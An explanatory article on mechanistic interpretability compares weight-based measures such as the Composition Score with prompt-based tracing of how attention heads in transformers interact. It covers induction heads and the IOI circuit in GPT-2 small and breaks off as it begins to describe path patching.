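# Measuring how attention heads interact: comparing weights and tracing particular inputs

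## What it means for one attention head to affect another

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), holds a vector of numbers for each token's position, and updates those vectors layer by layer. After the final layer, it uses the last position's vector to predict the next token. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use as a standard test model, has 12 layers of 12 heads each.

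Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by the computations of its parts. Attention heads are hard to explain one at a time, because what a head in layer 9 does, for example, depends on what heads in earlier layers have added to the vectors it reads. GPT-2 small contains 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and researchers want to know which pairs work together.

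There are two ways to study how one attention head affects another. One is to compare their weights, the numbers learned in training, to measure how far the directions one head writes coincide with the directions the other reads. The other is to run the model on particular prompts and trace what passes between the two heads. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, note that findings from specific inputs depend on those inputs, while an analysis of the weights can describe the model as a whole. The two methods can also give different results for the same pair of heads because of how attention is calculated.

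### The residual stream and a head's four matrices

The vector at each position is called the residual stream, and in GPT-2 small it has 768 entries. Each component adds its output to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the token's embedding (its starting vector) plus everything that earlier components wrote at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), whose notation most later work follows, describes the stream as a communication channel that connects all layers but does no processing itself.

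A head has four weight matrices. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ each turn the 768 numbers of the stream into 64, and $W_O$ turns 64 numbers back into 768. To update a destination position $d$, the head multiplies the stream there by $W_Q$ to get a query. It also multiplies the stream $x_s$ at every source position $s$ up to and including $d$ by $W_K$ to get a key. The dot product of the query and each key is an attention score. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives attention weights $A_{ds}$ that are positive and sum to 1. The head then computes a value, $W_V x_s$, at each source, averages the values using the attention weights, multiplies the average by $W_O$, and adds the result to the stream at $d$.

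Queries and keys count only through their dot product, and values reach the stream only through $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues therefore merge the four matrices into two, the QK matrix and the OV matrix:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V.$$

With these, the score and the head's output at $d$ are

$$\text{score}(d,s) = x_d^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_s, \qquad h_d = \sum_j A_{dj}\, W_{OV}\, x_j.$$

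The QK matrix governs where a head attends and the OV matrix governs what it writes once it has attended. (Models also divide the score by the square root of the head's dimension, which is 8 in GPT-2 small. It is simplest to count that factor as part of $W_{QK}$.)

Both matrices are 768 by 768, but anything that passes through them is reduced to 64 numbers. As Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) point out in *Talking Heads*, each matrix therefore has only 64 non-zero singular values. This means a head can read and write only within subspaces of the stream. A subspace is a set of directions closed under adding and scaling, like a plane through the origin of ordinary space. A head's output always lies in one 64-dimensional subspace. Its queries, keys and values each respond to a 64-dimensional subspace of their own and ignore anything perpendicular to it.

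Twelve subspaces of that size would fit into the stream without overlapping, and Elhage and colleagues observe that heads can easily avoid interacting. But Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, report that most earlier heads in GPT-2 small write at least something into the query or key subspace of any given later head. Since some overlap is normal, a small overlap between two heads is weak evidence of anything.

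Two tools from linear algebra help to grade the overlap. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top},$$

where the $u_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the $v_k$ likewise, and the strengths $\sigma_k$ run from largest to smallest. The score becomes a sum of terms $\sigma_k (u_k \cdot x_d)(v_k \cdot x_s)$. Each term pairs one direction at the destination with one direction at the source. The Frobenius norm is cruder: it is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of the $\sigma_k^2$, and it gives the size of the whole matrix as one number.

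### Three routes into a later head

A later head multiplies the residual stream by three matrices, which produce its queries, keys and values, so an earlier head's output can affect it in three ways. In query composition, the earlier head writes at the destination position and changes the later head's query. In key and value composition, the earlier head writes at a source position. Key composition changes the later head's key at that position, and value composition changes the information the later head moves from it.

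Merullo and colleagues pick one known example each of key, value and query composition. For key composition, they use previous-token heads and induction heads. Previous-token heads write information about the preceding token at each position, and induction heads match on that information to continue a repeated sequence. The other two examples come from the indirect object identification (IOI) task, where a model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the value composition example, duplicate-token heads detect that one name has occurred twice, and inhibition heads receive this signal through their values. In the query composition example, the inhibition heads change the queries of mover heads, which copy a name to the output, so that the mover heads attend less to "John".

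Query and key composition change where the later head attends, while value composition changes what information it moves without changing its attention pattern. Elhage and colleagues show that a value-composed pair behaves like a single extra head, a "virtual attention head", whose attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns and whose OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. Query and key composition do not reduce in this way, because the earlier head's output helps determine the later head's attention pattern. A later head computes both a key and a value from the same source position, so a single write by an earlier head can affect both. The labels therefore describe routes between heads, and one pair of heads may use several.

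Finding out which routes a trained model relies on requires experiments. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a model with two layers and one head per layer on a symbolic version of the IOI task, with six names and 60 possible sequences. Adhikari then used ablation, which means removing a component's output, or one path that it takes, and measuring how much worse the model performs. The second head drew on the first mainly through queries and keys. This setting is unusually favourable for such experiments because the residual stream has only eight dimensions and the model has no kinds of component other than attention heads.

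### The earlier head's exact share of a score

Take an earlier head $E$ and a later head $L$. The stream that $L$ reads at the destination is a sum, so one can split it into what $E$ wrote there and the remainder:

$$x_d = h_d^{E} + r_d.$$

Putting this into the formula for $L$'s score gives two terms,

$$x_d^{\top} W_{QK}^{L}\, x_s = (h_d^{E})^{\top} W_{QK}^{L}\, x_s + r_d^{\top} W_{QK}^{L}\, x_s.$$

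The first of them is the part of the score that $E$ supplies through the query. Writing out $h_d^{E}$ in full,

$$\text{share}(d,s) = \sum_j A_{dj}^{E}\;\, x_j^{\top}\, (W_{OV}^{E})^{\top} W_{QK}^{L}\;\, x_s,$$

where $x_j$ is the stream as it stood when $E$ read it, and $x_s$ is the stream as $L$ finds it some layers later. This involves no approximation. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, carry the split further, to every earlier component and every singular direction of the later head, and the pieces still add up exactly to the score before softmax.

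The key-side share has the same form, with $E$'s attention from the source position in place of its attention from the destination:

$$\sum_j A_{sj}^{E}\;\, x_d^{\top}\, W_{QK}^{L} W_{OV}^{E}\;\, x_j.$$

If $E$ wrote at both positions, one term involves both writes and appears in both shares, so adding the shares would count it twice.

In the query-side formula, the middle matrix, $(W_{OV}^{E})^{\top} W_{QK}^{L}$, is a product of fixed weights. Weight-based methods summarise this product or something close to it. For example, the Composition Score is the product's Frobenius norm divided by the norms of its two factors. The other terms depend on the prompt: where the earlier head attended ($A_{dj}^{E}$), the vector it read there ($x_j$), and the vector at the source position the later head is scoring ($x_s$).

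A Frobenius norm in effect replaces those missing factors with the assumption that the stream points in every direction equally often. If $x_j$ and $x_s$ were independent random vectors with standard normal entries, the average of the squared interaction $(x_j^{\top} M x_s)^2$ would be exactly the squared Frobenius norm of $M$. Real streams point in some directions much more often than others. Elhage and colleagues found that the token embeddings of their larger models concentrate in a relatively small fraction of the available dimensions. A large product between two heads may therefore lie along directions that the stream seldom takes, while two heads with a small product may still communicate steadily along one direction that is nearly always in use.

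Layer normalisation is one of two places where real models complicate the formula. Before a head reads the stream, this step subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scaling and shift. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that the operation is affine (a linear map plus a constant) if the standard deviation is treated as a constant, and that its learned weights can then be merged into the matrix that follows. In practice, this means dividing each component's part by the standard deviation of the whole stream, as *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) does. The split stays additive for the run that took place, but it does not predict what would happen without the earlier head, because deleting that head's output changes the standard deviation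 and so rescales every other component's part.

Rotary position embeddings, which many models newer than GPT-2 use, are the other complication. They rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The matrix between two positions then varies with the distance between them, so a head no longer has a single $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ that applies to every pair. Franco and colleagues recover a single matrix per head by moving the rotations, and any bias terms, into the token vectors. The same algebra then applies, but the vectors carry positional information that was never in the residual stream.

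The formula also covers only what the earlier head supplies directly. A head can influence a later one indirectly, through a third head in between or through the MLP layers, the transformer's other main component, which process each position separately. Those effects are part of the remainder $r_d$, so a head with a direct share of zero can still have a large indirect influence.

### One pair of heads on three prompts

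A share of a score is still some way from a change in attention, because softmax responds only to differences between positions. With two source positions, the attention on the first is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_1 - \text{score}_2)}},$$

and any amount added to both scores cancels.

A small constructed example shows how much this matters. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be perpendicular unit vectors. The earlier head looks for $a$ and writes $b$, so $W_{OV}^{E} = b\,a^{\top}$. The later head looks for $b$ at the destination and $c$ at the source, with strength 6, so $W_{QK}^{L} = 6\, b\, c^{\top}$. Their product is $6\, a\, c^{\top}$, and the earlier head's share of the score at source $s$ is

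$$6 \times \Big(\sum_j A_{dj}^{E}\, (a \cdot x_j)\Big) \times (c \cdot x_s).$$

Suppose the later head's softmax covers only two source positions, and nothing at the destination except the earlier head's output points along $b$. Without the earlier head, both positions score 0 and each receives attention of 0.5.

| Prompt | What the earlier head attends to | Added at position 1 | Added at position 2 | Later head's attention on position 1 |
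|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a position containing $a$ | 6 | 0 | 0.998 |
| B | a position containing $a$ | 6 | 6 | 0.5 |
| C | an empty position | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In prompt A, only position 1 contains $c$, and the earlier head's write determines where the later head attends. In prompt B, both positions contain $c$. The earlier head behaves as it did in prompt A and adds as much to the score at position 1, but the score at the other position rises by the same amount, so the later head's attention does not change. In prompt C, the earlier head attends to a position with nothing along $a$, so it adds nothing to the scores.

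Situations like prompt C are common in real models. Elhage and colleagues note that heads sometimes use certain tokens as a resting position when no token matches, and that the values at these positions are small. According to Franco and Crovella, heads normally attend to the first token when the destination needs no meaningful change. In an intermediate case, where the earlier head split its attention evenly between a position containing $a$ and an empty one, prompt A's 6 would become 3 and the later head's attention would be 0.953.

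The weights are the same on all three prompts, so any quantity computed from weights alone is too. The Composition Score of this pair is 1, its maximum, whether the earlier head completely redirects the later one or has no effect on it.

Two kinds of input-dependent measurement also give different results on prompt B. A method that records contributions would credit the earlier head with 6 points of the score at position 1, while a method that deletes the head's output and measures the change in attention weights would find no effect. Both results are correct. Researchers who split up scores have handled this difference in several ways. Franco and colleagues evaluate the whole row of competing positions and count a signal as important only if it raises one score relative to the others. Chen and colleagues use the spread of a component's contributions across positions, so a uniform shift counts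 as zero. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, list the parts of each score and acknowledge that the list does not directly explain the attention pattern, since positions compete.

A large contribution can also have little effect when attention is already nearly complete. If something else had put position 1 ahead by 6, the earlier head's further 6 would raise the attention on position 1 from 0.998 to 0.99999. Deleting that contribution would change almost nothing, although it makes up half of the final lead.

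### Can interact, do interact, matter

Even a real change in attention may not affect the model's output. The later head may move little information from the position it now attends to, or write something that no subsequent component uses. Other heads may also compensate for the change. In experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of heads to test one mechanism. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they were not altering, they needed fewer than half as many. They hypothesize that when one head stops attending to a position, a later one starts to. Testing whether an interaction matters therefore requires intervening on the model, by ablation or by path patching, which replaces what one component sends to another with its value from a different prompt.

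An overlap of weights shows that two heads can interact, but not that they do or that their interaction matters for an output. The algebra is most conclusive when the product of the two matrices is zero, because the earlier head's direct share is then zero on every prompt. Researchers don't find exact zeros in trained models, though, and a non-zero product shows only that an interaction is possible.

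The weights may be better evidence of interaction than that. Training shaped them on real text, and a close match between the direction one head writes and the direction another reads is unlikely to arise by accident among 768 dimensions, so a strong enough overlap in the right place would be evidence that the pair does something. But it is hard to say how strong the overlap must be and where to look for it. When Merullo and colleagues computed Composition Scores from whole matrices in GPT-2 small, pairs of heads already known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. When they first split the matrices into their singular directions, single directions stood out clearly. Much of the disagreement between weights and behaviour may therefore come from how researchers summarise the weights. They can check this by testing the summaries on pairs of heads whose behaviour they already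 know from other methods.

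## Previous-token heads and induction heads: a pair found in both weights and behaviour

Previous-token heads and induction heads are a good first test for a summary of the weights because researchers can say exactly what the earlier head has to write, what the later head has to read, and what the two should do together on any repeated text.

### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

Suppose a text contains the invented name "Marlow Quince" at positions 5 and 6, and "Marlow" appears again at position 20. The model should predict "Quince" even though the name never occurred in its training data. Two heads can do this in three steps.

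1. At position 6, the previous-token head attends to position 5 and writes the identity of "Marlow" into the stream. The stream at position 6 now holds "Quince" in one set of directions and "the token before this was Marlow" in another.
2. At position 20, the induction head computes a query from "Marlow". Its keys read the directions in which the previous-token head writes, so position 6 matches and receives most of the attention. Position 5 does not match, although "Marlow" is there, because the keys ignore the directions that hold a position's own token.
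3. The induction head's OV matrix copies "Quince" from position 6 to position 20, which makes "Quince" more likely as the next token.

The earlier head affects the later head's keys, so this is key composition. If the previous-token head puts all its attention on the preceding position, its share of the induction head's score at source $s$ is

$$x_d^{\top}\, W_{QK}^{L} W_{OV}^{E}\; x_{s-1}.$$

For induction to work, this number has to be large when positions $d$ and $s-1$ hold the same token and small otherwise. The matrix product therefore has to act roughly like a multiple of the identity matrix on the directions that encode tokens, and a large product without this structure is not enough.

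Elhage and colleagues tested induction heads on random tokens repeated three times, so knowing which words usually follow each other could not help. The heads still attended to the right positions. A single layer does not seem to be enough for this. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trained a one-layer transformer on sequences with repeated segments, and after 20,000 steps it had learned only how common each token was.

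An induction head's attention pattern alone does not prove that key composition produced it. Elhage and colleagues note that models that add position embeddings to the residual stream, as GPT-2 does, can use a second algorithm. The weights can help show which algorithm a model uses.

### The Composition Score

Elhage and colleagues introduced one score for each route from an earlier head $E$ to a later head $L$:

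$$\text{query: } \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{L\top} W_{OV}^{E}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{L}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{E}\rVert_F}, \qquad \text{key: } \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{L} W_{OV}^{E}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{L}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{E}\rVert_F}, \qquad \text{value: } \frac{\lVert W_{OV}^{L} W_{OV}^{E}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{OV}^{L}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{E}\rVert_F}.$$

All three lie between 0 and 1. Yamagiwa and colleagues rewrite the score with the singular value decomposition, which makes it easier to see what it measures:

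$$\text{CS}^2 = \sum_{i,j} p_i\, q_j\, (v_i \cdot u_j)^2.$$

The $v_i$ are the directions the later head reads, and the $u_j$ are the directions the earlier head writes. The weight $p_i$ is direction $i$'s share of the later matrix's total squared strength, and $q_j$ is direction $j$'s share for the earlier matrix. The squared score is a weighted average of squared cosines, in which the strongest directions count most.

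This form also gives the score to expect by chance. Two random directions in a stream of $d$ dimensions have an average squared cosine of $1/d$. Because the weights sum to 1, the average of $\text{CS}^2$ is also $1/d$, so unrelated heads typically score about $1/\sqrt{d}$. This is 0.036 in GPT-2 small ($d = 768$) and 0.125 in a toy model with $d = 64$. Scores from models of different widths are therefore comparable only after adjusting for this chance level. A score can also fall below it if the two heads use directions that are closer to orthogonal than random ones.

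A score of 1 requires each matrix to act along a single direction. If two heads each have 64 equally strong directions, and the later head reads from exactly the subspace the earlier one writes to, the score is only $1/\sqrt{64}$, or 0.125, even though the subspaces overlap completely. If the same two heads shared just one direction and were otherwise unrelated, the score in GPT-2 small would be about 0.039, barely above the random baseline of 0.036.

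The blog post *formalizing composition* examines this problem. It starts from the idea of counting the dimensions that two matrices share, and rejects it because trained matrices almost always have full rank, which would give nearly every pair the same count. It then turns to the score's denominator and describes a tighter one, which Nick Turner and Jack Strand proposed. Instead of multiplying the two norms, one pairs the strongest direction of one matrix with the strongest of the other, the second with the second, and so on:

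$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \sigma_i^2\, \tau_i^2},$$

where $\sigma_i$ and $\tau_i$ are the two matrices' singular values in descending order. The numerator can never exceed this, and it reaches it when both matrices use the same directions in the same order of importance. The perfectly matched heads with 64 equal directions would then score 1 instead of 0.125. But the change also moves the random level, to about 0.29 for equally strong directions in GPT-2 small, and that level now depends on how each head's strength is spread over its directions. A researcher who adopts the tighter denominator needs a separate baseline for each pair.

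Matrix norms also complicate the scores in real models. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small the norms of QK matrices are large in the first layer and shrink with depth, while those of OV matrices gradually grow. Value scores tended to be lower where the denominator was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.386. Standard preprocessing, which simplifies a model's weights without changing its output, also changed the scores substantially. A good measure of how two heads interact should not depend on whether this preprocessing is applied.

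### What the score found in a two-layer model

Elhage and colleagues computed the composition scores for every pair of heads in a two-layer model without MLP layers, subtracting the amount expected from random matrices of the same shapes. One first-layer head stood out for its high key-composition scores with several second-layer heads, which turned out to be induction heads. This first-layer head attends mainly to the previous token. There seemed to be no significant query or value composition.

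A high score shows only that the product of the matrices is large, and it would be just as high if the later head attended less to matching tokens instead of more. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiplied out the whole path from tokens to attention scores, including the step through the previous-token head, and examined its eigenvalues. Positive eigenvalues mean, roughly, that a token raises the score for the same token. For the induction heads, the eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive both for this path and for the path from attended tokens to the output, where copying requires them to be. A large product doesn't guarantee positive eigenvalues, so they were an independent check on the explanation, even though the key scores had picked out the heads in the first place.

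The published diagram of the scores was partly wrong, as Elhage and colleagues later reported. Their software used a shortcut that moves the last matrix in a product to the front, or the first to the end. This leaves a product's trace and non-zero eigenvalues unchanged, but it does change the Frobenius norm. For key composition they had meant to compute the first of these two quantities and had in effect computed the second:

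$$\lVert W_Q^{L\top} W_K^{L}\, W_O^{E} W_V^{E}\rVert_F \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lVert W_K^{L}\, W_O^{E} W_V^{E}\, W_Q^{L\top}\rVert_F.$$

The first measure is large if the later head's keys read what the earlier head writes. The second, faulty measure also requires the earlier head's values to read the same directions as the later head's queries. A previous-token head followed by an induction head meets both conditions, because the previous-token head's values and the induction head's queries both read token identity. The faulty measure was therefore close to an induction detector and filtered out other interactions.

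In the corrected diagram, key composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but there is more composition elsewhere. Mainly, two of the induction heads also use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens. The original diagram showed one clean connection partly because of the error.

The bug did not affect the evidence from running the model, which supports the finding about value composition. Elhage and colleagues recorded the model's attention patterns, then ran it again with those patterns fixed while limiting how many heads in a row a signal could pass through. Removing the paths through two heads barely affected the model's predictions. Fixing the patterns leaves query and key composition in place, so the result concerns only value composition.

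The score does not always work so well, even in models this small. When Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the test on a publicly available two-layer model, the score was high for only one of the two expected pairs, while their Projection Kernel was high for both.

### Several heads in each role

A table of scores may look untidy partly because several heads can share a job. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained small two-layer models with eight heads per layer on a labelling task. Each sequence contains two images of handwritten characters, each followed by an arbitrary label, and then repeats one of the images. The model has to give the label that followed that image earlier, which is induction with images in place of words.

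All eight second-layer heads came to behave like induction heads to some degree. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by about 1%, and removing any other single head had almost no effect. When Singh and colleagues switched off every second-layer head except the strongest, the model still reached 98% accuracy. It did about as well with only the strongest switched off and the other seven left on. They warn that removing components one at a time can lead researchers to dismiss a head that does perform the function they are studying.

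The first layer had three previous-token heads. Each was enough on its own to give at least one of the strongest induction heads better-than-chance accuracy, so the wiring is many-to-many. In such a model, an induction head can have several correct partners, and a weight-based measure should give several raised scores. Reporting only the top score would miss most of the circuit, as would removing one previous-token head at a time.

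Singh and colleagues also observed nontrivial value composition. When they forced every first-layer head to attend only to the previous token, the model learned much more slowly. They suspect that some first-layer heads normally help with copying by passing information through the induction heads' values. Elhage and colleagues' finding that value composition hardly matters may therefore be specific to their model and its training text.

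The directions that carry information between the two heads also differ from one training run to another. Singh and colleagues fixed the first layer to that of a fully trained network and trained only the second. The second layer learned much faster when the fixed layer came from the same initialisation as it did than when it came from a different one. All of these first layers worked, but they wrote their results to different parts of the residual stream. There is therefore no universal "previous token" direction, and one can only compare heads within the same model.

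### Scores that test for matching tokens

Song and colleagues designed two measures for this kind of pair and tracked them during training. Their toy model has two layers with one head each and no MLP layers. Each training sequence is 64 tokens long and contains a segment of 10 to 19 tokens that occurs twice among random tokens. Some tokens are much more common than others. They also tested the model on segments of 25 tokens drawn with equal probability to find out whether it had learned the copying rule.

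Their first measure, the diagonal score, takes the product $M = W_{QK}^{L} W_{OV}^{E}$ and compares its diagonal with the rest:

$$z = \frac{\text{mean of the diagonal entries} - \text{mean of all entries}}{\text{standard deviation of all entries}}.$$

If $M$ is a multiple of the identity plus noise, $z$ is a signal-to-noise ratio. When the entries average close to zero, $z$ is approximately the trace of $M$ (the sum of its diagonal entries) divided by its Frobenius norm. Because $z$ divides by this norm, which is the numerator of the Composition Score, a pair of heads can have a high diagonal score however small their product is. The trace is also the sum of the eigenvalues, so $z$ is related to Elhage and colleagues' eigenvalue test. In GPT-2 small, a matrix of random entries would typically score within a few hundredths of zero, while a product that matched tokens perfectly through 50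 shared dimensions would score about 7.

The second measure, the subspace matching score, compares the subspace spanned by the 10 strongest directions that the later head's keys read with the subspace spanned by the 10 strongest that the earlier head writes. The score is the largest cosine between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, so a single shared direction gives a score of 1. Chance levels are high, roughly 0.7 in the toy model's 64-dimensional stream and 0.2 in GPT-2 small. Song and colleagues got similar results when they averaged over directions instead of taking the best match, and when they used 5, 15 or 20 directions.

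In this toy model, the comparison has to be restricted to the strongest directions. Each layer has a single head as wide as the stream, so each head can read from and write to every direction in it. The heads' whole subspaces therefore overlap completely before training, and training can change only which directions are strong.

Early in training, the model learned which tokens were common, and its error fell on sequences like those in training but not on the new kind. At around step 2,000, it began to copy correctly on both kinds of sequence. Both weight scores rose abruptly at the same time, from about the level of random initial weights to close alignment. By the end of training, the first-layer head attended to the previous position even on random tokens, and the second-layer head attended to the token to be copied.

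The timing alone would be weak evidence, since many things change when a model suddenly improves. Song and colleagues strengthened the evidence for a link by restricting the repeated segments to a fixed pool. With fewer than 740 segments, the model failed to learn the rule within 20,000 steps, and when the pool was small it memorised the segments instead. The scores developed as in the main experiment with a pool of 1,000 segments, but very differently with a pool of 100. The alignment therefore accompanies learning the rule and is not needed for low error on familiar sequences.

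Song and colleagues do not explain why the alignment appears so suddenly. Singh and colleagues offer an explanation for a similar jump in their own models, which they tested by fixing parts of the computation in their finished state from the start of training and observing how the model learned the rest. The jump remained when they supplied a perfect previous-token attention pattern. When they supplied the whole matching operation, the model learned to copy smoothly, and when they supplied the first layer and the copying, it learned to match almost as smoothly. They conclude that the jump probably comes from the interaction between the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying.

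### A shared subspace in larger models

Large models have many heads of each type, in many layers. Song and colleagues identified these heads by behaviour alone. They ran each model on 100 prompts, each a block of 25 random tokens followed by the same block again, and ranked the heads by how much they attended to the previous token or to the token due to be copied. They compared weights only after choosing the heads this way, so the comparison could have contradicted the behavioural evidence.

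In GPT-2, pairs from the top 10 previous-token heads and top 10 induction heads had clearly higher diagonal and matching scores than random pairs. Results were consistent in nine other models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Most of these models use rotary position embeddings, and their scores use the QK matrix for a distance of zero. In the toy model, using distances of 5 to 20 instead made no significant difference.

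The choice of test text may affect which heads count as induction heads. HeadVis (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), a tool for browsing attention heads, measures the same kind of attention on ordinary text instead of random blocks of tokens. Its creators find that induction heads in early layers often copy literally. Tests on random tokens also select for literal copying.

From these alignments, Song and colleagues propose the common bridge representation hypothesis. It holds that the relevant earlier heads all write into one low-dimensional subspace $\mathcal{V}$ and that the relevant later heads all read from it:

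$$\mathcal{V} = \operatorname{span}(W_{OV}^{j}) = \operatorname{span}(W_{QK}^{k\top}) \quad \text{for every relevant earlier head } j \text{ and later head } k.$$

They do not expect exact equality in trained models. A more realistic version adds noise:

$$W_{OV}^{j} = V U^{\top} + \text{noise}, \qquad W_{QK}^{k} = U V^{\top} + \text{noise}.$$

The columns of $U$ and $V$ are two sets of perpendicular unit vectors. For induction, $U$ can represent the directions that encode a position's own token, and $V$ those that encode the token before it. A previous-token head reads a token's identity along $U$ and writes it along $V$. An induction head then compares the source's component along $V$ with the destination's component along $U$. The product of the two heads' matrices is approximately $UU^{\top}$, which acts as the identity on token directions, so the diagonal score is high.

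Song and colleagues tested the hypothesis by altering the models. They selected the heads in pairs with a diagonal score of at least 2.3, on average nine previous-token heads and seven induction heads per model. They then shuffled the induction heads' QK matrices among themselves and measured how well the model continued a random segment it had already seen twice. The probability of the correct tokens fell only mildly. The probability fell significantly when they instead replaced these matrices with QK matrices from random heads outside the group. Shuffling the previous-token heads' OV matrices also lowered the probability only mildly, while replacing them lowered it significantly.

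Shuffling is a weak test of a shared subspace, because induction would also survive it if each induction head had a private channel from its own previous-token head. Swapping the QK matrices would only change which head reads each channel, and that head would still find the right position and copy the token. The exception would be a QK matrix moved to a layer before the head that writes to its channel. The experiment does show that a QK matrix can work in another head of the group, so it does not depend on the particular OV matrix it was paired with.

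The second intervention is more informative. Song and colleagues stacked the induction heads' QK matrices and took the strongest directions that their keys read, 50 of them in GPT-2 and about a twentieth of the stream's dimensions in the other models. With $V$ now standing for those directions, they edited the quarter of all heads with the highest induction scores in one of two ways:

$$\text{keep: } W_{QK} \leftarrow W_{QK} V V^{\top}, \qquad \text{remove: } W_{QK} \leftarrow W_{QK}(I - V V^{\top}).$$

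The first edit lets the keys use only the chosen subspace, and the second lets them use everything else. Copying accuracy fell slightly under the first edit and sharply under the second. The sharp drop is not very surprising, since the subspace is made up of the strongest directions of some of the same heads. The small drop is striking because the keys could read only 50 of 768 dimensions. If ten induction heads in GPT-2 had used ten separate subspaces, 50 dimensions would have left them about five each. Results were similar for copying with a change from lower to upper case, for IOI and for learning categories from examples.

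A connection this wide also makes sense because a previous-token head has to pass on which of some 50,000 tokens came before, and a single number would hardly be enough. Consistent with this, Merullo and colleagues found no one-dimensional channel for this pair in GPT-2 small.

However, when heads share a subspace, overlap between their weights is weaker evidence that they communicate. Song and colleagues' selected GPT-2 heads include a previous-token head in layer 9, but none of the selected induction heads is in a later layer, so it cannot send anything directly to them, however well their weights match. If many heads write into one subspace and many read from it, we can tell from the weights which heads belong to the group, but not which one supplied the information on a given prompt.

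### The same weights on ordinary and symbolised prompts

Song and colleagues also measured how much models rely on induction heads for different inputs. In eight models of roughly 7 to 11 billion parameters, they removed the 50 heads with the highest induction scores by setting their attention weights to zero. Fifty heads is about 5% of the total in Llama 2 7B. For comparison, they removed 50 heads at random and repeated that five times.

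One of the tasks was IOI, which had an ordinary version with English names and a version that replaced the names with arbitrary symbols, so that "Anna and Matthew" became "&^ and #$". The model had to prefer the correct name or symbol out of two, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. On the ordinary prompts, removing the models' induction heads had little effect on accuracy. On the symbol prompts, it lowered accuracy significantly more than removing random heads did. A second task, in which the model had to infer categories from examples, showed the same contrast between category names and symbols.

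The two versions have the same sentence structure, their answers follow from the same rule, and the models' weights are identical for both. A score computed from the weights alone therefore could not have shown that the models need these heads for one version but not the other.

Song and colleagues suggest that models use memorised facts for ordinary prompts and have to combine them with induction when the symbols are unfamiliar. Their experiments on mathematics show that models can lose accuracy even when the wording is familiar. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, with ten worked solutions in the prompt, and a variant in which they replaced names and objects with symbols and changed the numbers. The table gives the share of correct answers for two models with 70 billion parameters.

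| Model and questions | No heads removed | 150 induction heads removed | 150 random heads removed | 250 induction heads removed | 250 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Llama 2, symbolised | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3, ordinary | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3, symbolised | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

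With 150 induction heads removed, Llama 3 shows the same pattern as on IOI, still answering the ordinary questions but losing about a third of its accuracy on the symbolised ones. With 250 removed, it does equally badly on both. Llama 2's accuracy drops heavily on both versions at either level. (Scores on the symbolised questions start higher because Song and colleagues built them from 12 problems that a smaller Llama 2 model could already solve.) Song and colleagues suggest that step-by-step solutions depend on copying, because each step reuses numbers from earlier ones. If so, the effect of removing induction heads depends on whether the answer requires copying from the context, and unfamiliar symbols are only one thing that can make copying necessary.

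Despite the robustness on ordinary IOI prompts, the induction heads may attend and write there much as they do on the symbolised prompts. Other components may supply the same answer, just as the seven weaker heads in Singh and colleagues' model made up for the loss of the strongest. Finding out what the induction heads contribute on an ordinary prompt requires tracing what passes between heads while the model processes it.

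## The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small: interactions mapped by intervening on prompts

The standard example of such tracing is the IOI task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked backwards from GPT-2 small's answer, looking at each step for the heads that had changed the inputs of the heads already found. Their circuit (the set of components responsible for a behaviour) contains 26 attention heads in seven roles. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for finding circuits, calls IOI the most-replicated task in the field.

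Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filled with random first names, places and objects, with the two names in either order. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name ("Mary") minus that of the other name ("John"). A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. Over 100,000 prompts, the logit difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the other, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

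### Path patching

Path patching tests one route from a sending head to a receiving head. For example, the sender can be head 8.6 (head 6 of layer 8, counting both from zero), and the receiver can be the queries of the name mover heads, which copy a name to the output.

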